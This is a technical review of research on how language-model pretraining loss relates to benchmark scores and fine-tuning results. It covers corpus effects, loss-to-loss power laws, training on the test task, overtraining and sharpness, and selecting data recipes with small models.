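|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.01 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.96 | 2.18 | 3.62 | 1.91 |
| WinoGrande | 1.66 | 1.77 | 2.61 | 1.46 |
| MMLU | 3.57 | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

About 90% of the improvement over the sigmoid came from using past scores and a more flexible model, and about 10% came from the token probabilities. That split mostly reflects MMLU, because 57 of the 66 tasks are MMLU subjects. On the other nine tasks, the token probabilities contributed nearly 20% of the improvement, based on the published errors. On HellaSwag, adding the token probabilities cut the remaining error almost in half.

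Adding the average probability made the predictions worse on most benchmarks. Extra information can't hurt an ideal predictor, so this probably reflects how the network learned from a limited number of runs. Still, it suggests that the average contained little useful information beyond the past scores.

Some of the sigmoid's 3.56-point error comes from differences between training corpora, because a single curve per task had to fit all 24. A developer working with one corpus would not face that part of the error. The 3.56 points therefore reflect more than what an average loss leaves out.

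Unlike the two-step method, the network needs the first fifth of the run it is predicting, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. Every version of the network also used past scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well token-level losses alone would predict a benchmark.

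## What happens when the training text or the architecture changes

Models of different sizes trained on one corpus share a curve of score against loss. Changing the tokenizer, architecture, optimizer or corpus could move a model onto a different curve. Changing the corpus evidently can, since the curves that Gadre and colleagues fitted for C4 and RedPajama were about five points of error apart at the same loss on C4 text. To test whether the other choices matter as much, researchers have to change one while keeping the rest fixed.

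### One change at a time

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the curve that relates a model's loss on general text to its zero-shot answer loss on ten benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Easy. Starting from a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages filtered for educational value, they changed one element at a time, trained again from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and measured the effect of each change as the area between the old and new curves, with losses running from 0 to 2 bits per byte.

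| What changed | Alternatives | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | FineWeb-Edu, C4, the Pile without its copyrighted parts | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba | 0.02 |
| Model size | 59 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 or 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, its schedule, weight decay | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |

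Dividing these areas by the width of the range gives average gaps of 0.11 bits per byte for the corpus and about 0.01 for everything else. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the larger Llama models reached a loss of about 0.9 bits per byte on FineWeb-Edu, so much of the range lies below any loss they achieved. That uncertainty is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

The architecture result is the surprising one. Llama is a transformer, which compares each token with all the earlier ones in its window. Mamba is a state-space model, which instead carries a running summary of fixed size through the text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list pairs of Llama and Mamba models after about 8 billion tokens of training. Here are the losses, in nats per token, for the pairs with about 420 million parameters:

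| Training corpus | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag answer loss | ARC-Easy answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 6.07 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 6.25 |

Models trained on the Pile and models trained on C4 have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, but the C4 models are better on HellaSwag by about 0.3 nats, and the Pile models are better on ARC-Easy by about the same amount. No single validation loss could rank the two corpora correctly for both benchmarks. The C4 models even beat the FineWeb-Edu models on HellaSwag, although their loss on FineWeb-Edu text is 0.4 nats higher.

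On HellaSwag, the two architectures never differ by more than 0.03 nats. On ARC-Easy, they differ by 0.46 nats when trained on FineWeb-Edu, as large a gap as some of those between corpora. In a second set of pairs, with about 366 million parameters, the ARC-Easy gaps range from 0.21 to 0.36 nats, and Mamba is ahead in two of the three pairs. Architecture therefore has little effect on the average over benchmarks and no consistent effect on ARC-Easy, but two models with equal loss can still differ substantially on one benchmark.

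The first version of the paper reported that the tokenizer also mattered, though less than the corpus, and its abstract named both as the factors that determine the curve. The latest version calls the tokenizer's influence negligible. The switch from nats per token to bits per byte probably explains most of the difference. A new tokenizer can lengthen tokens by different proportions in web text and in benchmark answers, which moves a model off a per-token curve even if its predictions are no better or worse.

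Models trained on the Pile with and without duplicate documents lay on the same curve, presumably because the mixture of text stayed much the same. Some changes to training may matter more than the ones in the table. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work in which Saunshi and colleagues deepened a model during training by copying layers from its smaller version, and the relationship between perplexity and accuracy was then quite different. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also suspect that weight tying, which uses one set of parameters for both reading and predicting tokens, might shift the curve. Their result covers conventional training. The largest model they trained had 420 million parameters, but public models with up to 20 billion followed the same pattern.

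### Shifted power laws

The curves have a simple form, which Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed after training 88 models on each of six corpora:

answer loss = K · (L − E)^κ + F

L is the model's loss on its own training corpus, and E is the floor of that loss, as in the usual scaling law. F is the lowest answer loss that unlimited training on that corpus would give. K and κ are fitted constants.

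The usual scaling laws would predict a power law of this kind. If L − E shrinks with compute as C^(−a), and the answer loss minus F shrinks as C^(−b), then the answer loss minus F is proportional to (L − E)^(b/a), so κ is b/a, the ratio of the two rates of improvement. When κ is below 1, each further equal reduction in L lowers the answer loss by more than the last one did, and when κ is above 1, the returns diminish.

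For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, E is 1.97. HellaSwag has K = 0.93, κ = 1.08 and F = 2.12, and ARC-Easy has K = 4.68, κ = 0.36 and F = 0.07. These constants give:

| Training loss | HellaSwag answer loss | ARC-Easy answer loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.08 | 4.80 |
| 2.7 | 2.78 | 4.25 |
| 2.4 | 2.49 | 3.52 |

HellaSwag's answer loss falls almost one for one with the training loss, as expected for a benchmark of ordinary-looking passages. ARC-Easy's answer loss falls faster and faster as the training loss falls. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that ARC-Easy questions resemble rare text in the corpus, which only larger or longer-trained models learn to predict.

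ARC-Easy's floor of 0.07 is hard to believe. It would mean a model with unlimited training gives the official wording of each answer a probability of about 93% per token, although many answers could be worded differently. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say these floors are very hard to estimate, and they expect errors in them to be the main reason a forecast fails far beyond the data.

The floors are still useful for comparing training corpora. On HellaSwag, the estimated floor is 2.08 for models trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, but 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder, which contains only code. According to the fitted laws, a FineWeb-Edu model reaches a HellaSwag loss of about 2.5 with roughly a billion parameters and 12 billion tokens. By these estimates, a model trained only on code would never do much better on HellaSwag than that small model, however low its loss on code became.

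The laws can also help a developer who has trained a large model on one corpus, such as FineWeb-Edu, estimate how it would have turned out on another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained eight small models on the new corpus, paired each with a FineWeb-Edu model of the same size and training length, and fitted a power law between the paired losses. They then predicted the answer loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on the new corpus with 20 times the compute of the largest runs in their main grid. The table gives the relative errors of these predictions, averaged over five new corpora.

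| Basis of the prediction | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu models' training loss | 1.6% | 10.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu models' answer loss | 1.2% | 17.6% |
| Compute, using only the eight new models | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Scaling law in N and D, using only the eight new models | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Assumption that the corpus makes no difference | 9.2% | 24.8% |

The last row shows how much the choice of corpus matters. On HellaSwag, any of the other methods removes most of the error in that row, but borrowing from FineWeb-Edu helps only slightly. On ARC-Easy, even the best method is off by 10%. Bhagia and colleagues overestimated the ARC-Easy answer loss by slightly more than 10%, which lowered their predicted accuracy for the smaller target by about 4 points.

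Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested whether the corpus changes the relationship between answer loss and accuracy by plotting one against the other for all six corpora. The points fell roughly on one curve per benchmark, apart from some at high losses on HellaSwag and SciQ. When they plotted accuracy against training loss instead, each corpus had its own curve. So the corpus seems to affect mainly how well a model predicts the right answers, and to have much less effect on how accurate a model is at a given answer loss.

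In experiments on a single corpus, the loss on C4 text predicted accuracy better on average than the answer loss did, because it was steadier. But the C4 loss can be consistently wrong when comparing models trained on different corpora, so the answer loss is safer to use there.

### Moving the normalization layers

Researchers have since put the claim that architecture matters little to a harder test. A transformer contains normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them from becoming extremely large or small. The original design put these layers after each block of computation (post-norm), and most later models put them before (pre-norm). Post-norm models are difficult to train, and according to Lourie and colleagues, the field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

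They reran the comparison with models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, all trained on FineWeb-Edu. At each size they chose training settings at random, including the learning rate, batch size and number of layers. They tried 128 combinations per size for pre-norm, and 511, 512 and 128 respectively for post-norm. Compute grows with the square of model size here, so one billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters or 65,536 at 4 million. By this estimate, all 1,535 runs together used less compute than five billion-parameter runs.

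On several benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, models of both designs followed a common trend between loss and accuracy at every size. The random settings make this a stricter test, because many runs were badly tuned, and a large model with a poor learning rate could end up with the same loss as a small, well-tuned one. If a poor learning rate damaged abilities in a way that loss does not reflect, those runs should have strayed from the trend.

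In this test, Lourie and colleagues judged the trend by eye, used models that are tiny by current standards, and did not include HellaSwag or WinoGrande. A difference of a point or two between the designs could easily go unnoticed in such plots.

Using the common trend, Lourie and colleagues compared how much compute each design needed to reach a given loss. Pre-norm needed less within the range of the experiment. Beyond that range, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design was assumed to have its own floor in the scaling law, but never did if they shared one. Small models provide little evidence about the floor, so the researchers gave more weight to the comparison near the range they had tested and to how much harder post-norm was to tune.

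They restrict the method to changes in the model, because changing the data breaks the correspondence between perplexity and capability. Their own experiments don't test this restriction, since every model was trained on the same corpus. They base the restriction on work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. A developer who wants to pick the best corpus from small training runs therefore needs something other than a single validation loss.

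### Low perplexity without few-shot ability

An older South Korean study, *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2022), found a more severe failure. The researchers split the corpus of HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3, by source and trained a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters on each part. All the models shared a tokenizer, and their perplexity was measured on the same mixture of text from all seven sources, so the figures are comparable. The table shows few-shot results, with 70 solved examples in each prompt, on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive and sorting news headlines into seven topics. The reviews are scored by accuracy and the headlines by F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Always giving the most common answer would score 50.4 on the reviews and 8.3 on the headlines.

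| Training text | Perplexity | Reviews, few-shot | Reviews, zero-shot | Headlines, few-shot | Headlines, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5 | 75.3 | 60.7 | 49.3 |
| Online communities | 171 | 57.8 | 69.4 | 11.0 | 38.1 |
| Question-and-answer site | 188 | 54.7 | 65.4 | 9.2 | 36.1 |
| Comment threads | 225 | 79.8 | 57.7 | 36.2 | 32.5 |
| Modu (five public datasets) | 226 | 69.9 | 72.5 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
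| News | 235 | 50.7 | 55.0 | 14.4 | 48.0 |
| Encyclopedias | 549 | 53.8 | 43.0 | 28.0 | 30.2 |

The models trained on online communities and on the question-and-answer site have the second- and third-lowest perplexities, but with examples in the prompt they classify headlines barely better than always giving the same answer would. Both can do the task to some degree, since they score above 35 without examples, but adding examples lowers their scores.

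Zero-shot scores follow perplexity more closely than few-shot scores do, as Shin and colleagues also noted. The rank correlation between low perplexity and a high score, calculated from the table, is 0.79 zero-shot and 0.68 few-shot on the reviews, and 0.61 zero-shot and 0.07 few-shot on the headlines. With seven models, only the difference on the headlines is large enough to take seriously. Even zero-shot, the news model does far better on headlines than its perplexity would suggest, no doubt because it was trained on so many of them.

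The corpora differ in size as well as source, from 1.7 billion tokens of encyclopedias to 150 billion of blogs, but size doesn't explain the pattern. Shin and colleagues also trained one model on blogs and another on community posts, using 27 billion tokens for each. The models had similar perplexities, 166 for blogs and 170 for community posts, but the blog model had few-shot scores of 80.3 on the reviews and 48.2 on the headlines, while the community model scored 49.9 and 8.6.

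Mixing sources sometimes fixed the problem. A model trained on both community posts and the question-and-answer site scored 57.0 on few-shot headlines, although models trained on either source alone scored no higher than 11. But a model trained on community posts and news scored 8.2 few-shot and 47.3 zero-shot, with a perplexity of 154. The researchers suggest that varied text contains many prediction tasks, and that learning many of them teaches a model to pick up a new one from a prompt. This does not explain why blogs alone were enough or why adding news did not help.

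Within a single training run, few-shot scores rose steadily as perplexity fell, so the usual relation held as long as the corpus stayed the same. The models were small and trained on unusually narrow text, and models trained on a modern mixture of web pages, books and code would probably not fail so badly. But Shin and colleagues separated two things that a few-shot score combines, knowledge of the task and the ability to use examples, and general perplexity predicted the second particularly poorly. When they fine-tuned the models on the tasks instead of prompting them, the differences between corpora became much smaller.

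### Training on the test task

Developers now often choose pretraining text with benchmarks in mind. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training, such as adding exam-style questions to the corpus. This is different from leaking the test questions, and they do not regard it as cheating. But it makes scores harder to compare, because a model can improve on a benchmark by becoming familiar with its type of question.

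Suppose two models can answer the same questions, and each would score 60% on a four-option test if it always used the lettered options correctly. One uses the letters correctly on 90% of questions and guesses on the rest, so it scores 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 25%, or 56.5%. The other uses them correctly on only 20% of questions and scores 32%. A modest amount of exam-style text in the corpus could produce that difference while hardly changing the loss on ordinary web pages.

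Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models released before and after November 2023 and found that the newer ones scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same compute. To check whether the newer models were simply better, they also compared the models on ARC and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score with continuations. The newer models had no clear advantage with that scoring, but they scored higher when the researchers rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, in the style of MMLU.

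Familiarity with lettered questions can explain why the lead appeared only with letters. Better knowledge of science or everyday events can't explain it, because the questions and right answers were the same in both formats. Pythia-6.7B, an older model, had the same trouble with letters in the tests by Gu and colleagues.

This also bears on the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that sudden jumps in ability gradually disappear as models train on the test task, because smaller models start to score above chance. The loss at which benchmark scores rise above chance therefore depends partly on how much similar material the training corpus contains.

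### Fine-tuning every model first

As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same set of relevant questions before testing. A model whose developer had already supplied such questions gains little from this, while an unprepared one catches up. After this fine-tuning, the newer models' advantage at equal compute on MMLU and GSM8K largely vanished.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) applied the idea much more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. When they tested the models as released, the rankings often differed between benchmarks, even those meant to measure similar skills. After they fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions, the rankings agreed much better, as did rankings by perplexity and by benchmark score, which had been only loosely related before.

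That is good evidence that much of the disagreement between loss and scores among public models comes from uneven preparation. It also fits the Korean results, where fine-tuning shrank the gaps between corpora that had appeared under prompting. But it does not show that perplexity can replace the benchmarks. The models vary widely in size, which makes any two measures of quality more likely to agree, and a modest amount of fine-tuning cannot supply knowledge that was missing from the corpus. For example, a model trained only on code would quickly learn the format of a science test but still answer the questions incorrectly.

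A score after fine-tuning measures what a model could do with preparation, which is useful to a developer choosing a base model to build on. Someone who plans to prompt the model as it is would want the ordinary few-shot score, which includes all the effects of familiarity.

Fine-tuning needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning that requires no separate training set. The same models had ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, and this method brought the rankings much closer together, about as close as ordinary fine-tuning had. Because a model could adapt to the particular test questions, the researchers also checked the method on held-out ones, and the results were consistent.

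## Models with equal loss that differ after fine-tuning

Among public models of many sizes, fine-tuning made rankings by perplexity and by benchmark score agree more closely, but among models of one size it can make them agree less. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model and found that, of two versions, the one with lower perplexity usually performed worse after fine-tuning.

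### Fifty versions of one model

The 50 versions all came from a single model, trained further on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a mixed corpus of mostly web text, with a different recipe each time. Thirty-five versions covered every combination of seven training objectives and five learning rates. One objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Another, span corruption, hides short stretches of text and trains the model to fill them in. Most of the others were mixtures. Ten more versions varied the proportions of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia, and the last five used documents selected by length, labelled by source, or both.

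Zeng and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example questions with their correct answers. They grouped the results into three tasks:

- commonsense questions, from five datasets that include HellaSwag and WinoGrande
- factual questions with a retrieved document in the prompt
- factual questions answered from memory

Fifty versions make 1,225 pairs. The study counted how often an indicator measured before fine-tuning correctly predicted which version in a pair would score higher afterward.

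| Indicator | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next token | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| One-shot commonsense score | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Five-shot score with a document | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Five-shot score from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

Choosing the version with lower ordinary perplexity was wrong in 62% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Always choosing the version with higher ordinary perplexity would have worked about as well as using perplexity on hidden spans. The few-shot score with a document was the best single indicator overall. The few-shot score from memory was wrong more often than right about fine-tuned answers from memory, even though both involve the same task.

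A classifier that combined all five indicators got 73% to 75% of pairs right on versions it had not seen. It was right about 90% of the time for the pairs furthest apart after fine-tuning and about half the time for the closest ones. Perplexity became less accurate as the gap within a pair widened.

### The same objective at different learning rates

One objection is that next-token perplexity is an unfair test of models trained to fill in gaps. The span-corruption versions, which were trained this way, had some of the worst perplexities and some of the best fine-tuned commonsense scores. That alone would produce many pairs in which the model with better perplexity does worse after fine-tuning.

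The published scores allow a fairer comparison because, within each objective, five versions differ only in learning rate. This gives 70 pairs with the same objective, corpus and size. The table shows how often the version with lower perplexity scored higher, excluding ties.

| Task | Prompted, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 42 of 66 (64%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
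| With a document | 20 of 68 (29%) | 11 of 66 (17%) |
| From memory | 50 of 68 (74%) | 16 of 68 (24%) |

The five span-corruption versions are the clearest case. With each step from the best perplexity to the worst, their one-shot commonsense scores fell, from 60.3% to 56.5% overall, while their fine-tuned scores rose, from 70.3% to 75.4%.

These pairs are not independent, because a higher learning rate usually raised both perplexity and the fine-tuned score. The evidence is therefore closer to seven observations than to 67. The published table also has some odd entries. Two pairs of versions have identical results in every column, and one version scores 0.15% from memory after fine-tuning, while similar versions score around 36%. That version affects only the last row above, and dropping it changes the percentages by a few points at most.

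### Flat and sharp minima

Two older studies had found similar mismatches. For *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained and fine-tuned more than 200 transformers with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. Pretraining loss depended on the number of parameters and hardly at all on the model's shape (its depth and width), but fine-tuned scores depended on both size and shape. In their main example, a model with 12 layers each in its encoder and decoder had better perplexity than one with 32 in each, but scored lower on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks (76.5 against 79.9). Such reversals were not unusual among models of similar size, though Tay and colleagues accept that a tiny model won't beat a huge one whatever its shape.

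Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, investigated why models with equal loss can differ on other tasks. They trained models to fill in masked words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and continued until the models had nearly reached it. Models with almost the same loss still differed in how useful they were for other tasks. Larger models did better, and so did models that kept training after the loss had stopped improving. Liu and colleagues also tried adding a training objective designed to make the model transfer badly. The table shows the effect of this objective on two tasks about the hidden grammar that generated each sentence. For these tasks, they trained only a linear classifier on each model's internal representations, a method called linear probing.

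| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table gives the right probabilities, so its loss is perfect, but it has the worst scores because it has no internal representation of the sentence for a classifier to use. Loss measures only a model's outputs, while fine-tuning and probing results also depend on how the model computes those outputs.

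Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness. The loss can be pictured as the height of a surface, with the model's parameters as a position on it. A small change to the parameters raises the loss much less in a flat valley than in a sharp one. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the surface in every direction. At the same loss of 3.20, the normal model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7% on a third task, while the model trained to transfer badly had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

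Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a simple approximation for why sharpness should matter in fine-tuning:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · d² · κ

If two models start with equal loss and their parameters move equally far during fine-tuning, the one whose loss has twice the curvature in the direction of movement forgets about twice as much of what it had learned. This approximation holds only for small moves, and it doesn't measure how well a model learns the new task.

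### When longer pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse

The results on artificial text don't show whether this matters for ordinary language models, which never get near the lowest possible loss. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a practical case in OLMo-1B, an open model with public checkpoints. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion training tokens. After fine-tuning on a dataset of conversations, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks such as ARC. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

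Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model might not have reached the point where the harm begins.

They also trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters raised perplexity more in the models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first, longer pretraining improved the base model by more than it increased this damage, but eventually the added damage outweighed the improvement and the modified model got worse. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented this on some tasks but not others.

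Their theoretical model shows how more learning can hurt. A simple linear network learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss, but it also gives later noise another direction in which to do damage, which adds about 2nγ²σ, where n is the network's width and γ² is the variance of the noise. The net change is

(2nγ² − σ) · σ

If nγ² is 0.1, a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the final loss by 0.15, but a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Once only weak features remain, further pretraining improves the base model but worsens the modified model.

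### The role of the learning rate

In the OLMo-1B run, the learning rate fell as the token count rose, so either could have caused the harm. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the harm mainly to the learning rate. They tested checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was steady. When the learning rate fell, both sharpness and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped.

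Rofin and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. It also doesn't fully explain why the small models that Springer and colleagues trained became more fragile with more tokens, since all of them ended with a learning rate of zero. But a longer schedule includes more steps at a low learning rate, so those runs can't separate the two causes either.

A more direct test changes only the learning-rate schedule. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on FineWeb-Edu. For each measure, the table compares a constant learning rate with the best of six decaying schedules.

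| Model | Validation loss | Zero-shot average, before fine-tuning | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 1.5 points lower | 0.7 points higher |

The loss difference at 8 billion parameters slightly exceeds the estimated gap between the two smallest GPT-3 models, so it is not small. The gains after fine-tuning are modest but in the same direction in every row. Yano and colleagues used HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC and similar tests before fine-tuning, and MMLU, TruthfulQA and an instruction-following test after it. This is a weakness because the change of tests could partly explain the reversal. Springer and colleagues avoided that problem by running the same benchmarks before and after.

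Yano and colleagues also found that the decaying schedules led to sharper models, and that sharper models scored lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71. The correlation is based on only seven models, too few to rule out chance.

Watts and colleagues provide better evidence for flatness because they changed it deliberately. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with and without sharpness-aware minimization, a method for finding parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, and then fine-tuned the models on code. At the same final loss on code, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 in the ordinary model and by 0.1 in the flatter one. The advantage remained when they compared models that had started with equal pretraining loss. On OLMo-2-1B, using the method for the last 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

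Watts and colleagues also found that higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model's loss worse. This fits the pattern in the 50 versions, although Zeng and colleagues did not measure flatness, and they measured performance on the new task rather than forgetting.

### A case that flatness does not explain

Chemical language models read molecules written as strings of symbols, and chemists fine-tune them to predict properties such as toxicity. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, varied model size, data and training time separately and tested the results on 36 tasks. Loss fell in every case, but the effect on the tasks depended on how they had lowered it:

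- Larger models, up to 204 million parameters, had lower loss and usually better scores.
- More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, after which scores levelled off or got worse.
- With longer training, fine-tuned scores soon stopped improving. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower loss went with *worse* linear-probe scores.

The tests of data and training time used a model with only 4.9 million parameters. A single pass over the full 42 billion tokens is about 8,700 tokens per parameter, which is extreme overtraining. But sharpness fell steadily during the run and the learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so neither sharpening nor a falling learning rate can explain why the probe scores declined. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing checkpoints on a small sample of the target task instead of relying on loss or flatness.

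### Does this contradict the fixed-corpus result?

Mayilvahanan et al. and Lourie et al. found that training settings barely changed how loss relates to benchmark results when the corpus was fixed. Both groups tested models before fine-tuning, so their findings can hold even if the same models differ after fine-tuning.

Most of the evidence supports this way of reconciling the results. Longer pretraining improved OLMo-1B's prompted scores but worsened its fine-tuned scores. In the pairs of models that differ only in learning rate, lower perplexity was associated with better prompted scores on two of the three tasks and worse fine-tuned scores on all three.

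Small differences in loss can't be the main reason perplexity's accuracy is only 16%, because they would make perplexity uninformative and push its accuracy towards 50%. Something must both raise the loss and help fine-tuning, as a higher learning rate appears to do. Changes of training objective probably account for some of the errors across all 50 versions, but the reversal is at least as strong when the objective stays the same.

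Loss does not fully predict prompted scores either. Perplexity also misranked models on few-shot scores with a document. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model with a constant learning rate had the highest loss of the seven models Yano and colleagues compared, but its zero-shot average was higher than that of four others. I would therefore trust the fixed-corpus result for broad trends in prompted scores, but not for choosing between two models of the same size whose losses differ by a tenth of a nat.

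All of these studies used supervised fine-tuning or simpler changes to the parameters, and none tested the reinforcement learning that developers now apply to their strongest models.

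## Choosing between training recipes with small models

Developers can't afford to train a large model with every recipe they are considering, so they train a small model with each one and use the best recipe for the large run. This works only if recipes keep their ranking as models get larger. Testing that requires training several large models, including some with recipes that ranked last among the small models.

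In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 25 training corpora. These included public web corpora such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu, versions of the mixed corpus Dolma with the code or the Reddit posts removed, and differently filtered web text. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each corpus, using about 100 tokens per parameter. They trained each combination of corpus and size three times, using a different random seed each time to set the starting parameters and the order of the text. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU hours.

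The researchers ranked the corpora by the billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, and treated this ranking as the true one. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of corpora that a smaller experiment puts in the same order as this ranking. Random guessing would average 50%. Without ties, decision accuracy equals (τ + 1) ÷ 2, where τ is Kendall's τ, so the two rankings of Norwegian models with a τ of −0.6 agreed on only 20% of pairs.

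Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of pairs in the same order as the billion-parameter runs did, using about 2% of the compute. The rankings improved steadily with more compute. An unfinished run of a larger model was as useful as a finished run of a smaller one that had used the same compute.

Benchmarks became useful at very different scales. ARC-Easy gave reliable rankings with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande were of almost no use until the small models passed a certain size. HellaSwag accuracy follows loss very closely across model sizes, but it evidently doesn't separate corpora well at a single small size.

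### Extrapolating each recipe

A ranking at one size can't show whether one recipe will overtake another at a larger size. A developer could instead train models of several sizes on each recipe, fit a curve to each recipe's results, and compare the forecasts. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, most of which were variants of predicting answer loss from compute and then accuracy from answer loss. None led to better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single size with the same compute.

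When the researchers fitted the curves to every size below a billion parameters, five of the eight versions predicted the largest models' accuracy to within about 3 points on average. The other three were off by 17 points or more. An error of 3 points may not change the ranking of recipes, because errors that all recipes share cancel in a comparison. Estimating how fast each recipe improves with compute is harder. Suppose recipe B is 1 point behind recipe A at 150 million parameters. The billion-parameter runs use about 52 times as much compute, or 1.7 tenfold increases, so B catches up if it gains 0.6 points more than A per tenfold increase in compute. A difference that small is hard to detect when each score has an error of about a point.

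The fitted curves often crossed, though real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise. The gap in size between a small experiment and a commercial model is much larger, so more recipes may change rank and the 80% figure may not hold.

### The cost of a wrong choice

Decision accuracy counts all misordered pairs equally, but a developer uses only the top of the ranking. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), an audit of the DataDecide results, gives an extreme example in which the worst corpus is moved to the top of an otherwise correct ranking. Only 24 of the 300 pairs are then in the wrong order, so decision accuracy is still 92%, but the developer picks the worst corpus and loses 7.6 points of average accuracy. None of the smaller sizes had a decision accuracy above 89%, so decision accuracy alone could not guarantee a choice within a point of the best at any of them.

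This is a worst case. Across the 13 smaller sizes, higher decision accuracy usually went with a smaller loss from choosing the top-ranked corpus (Kendall's τ of 0.82).

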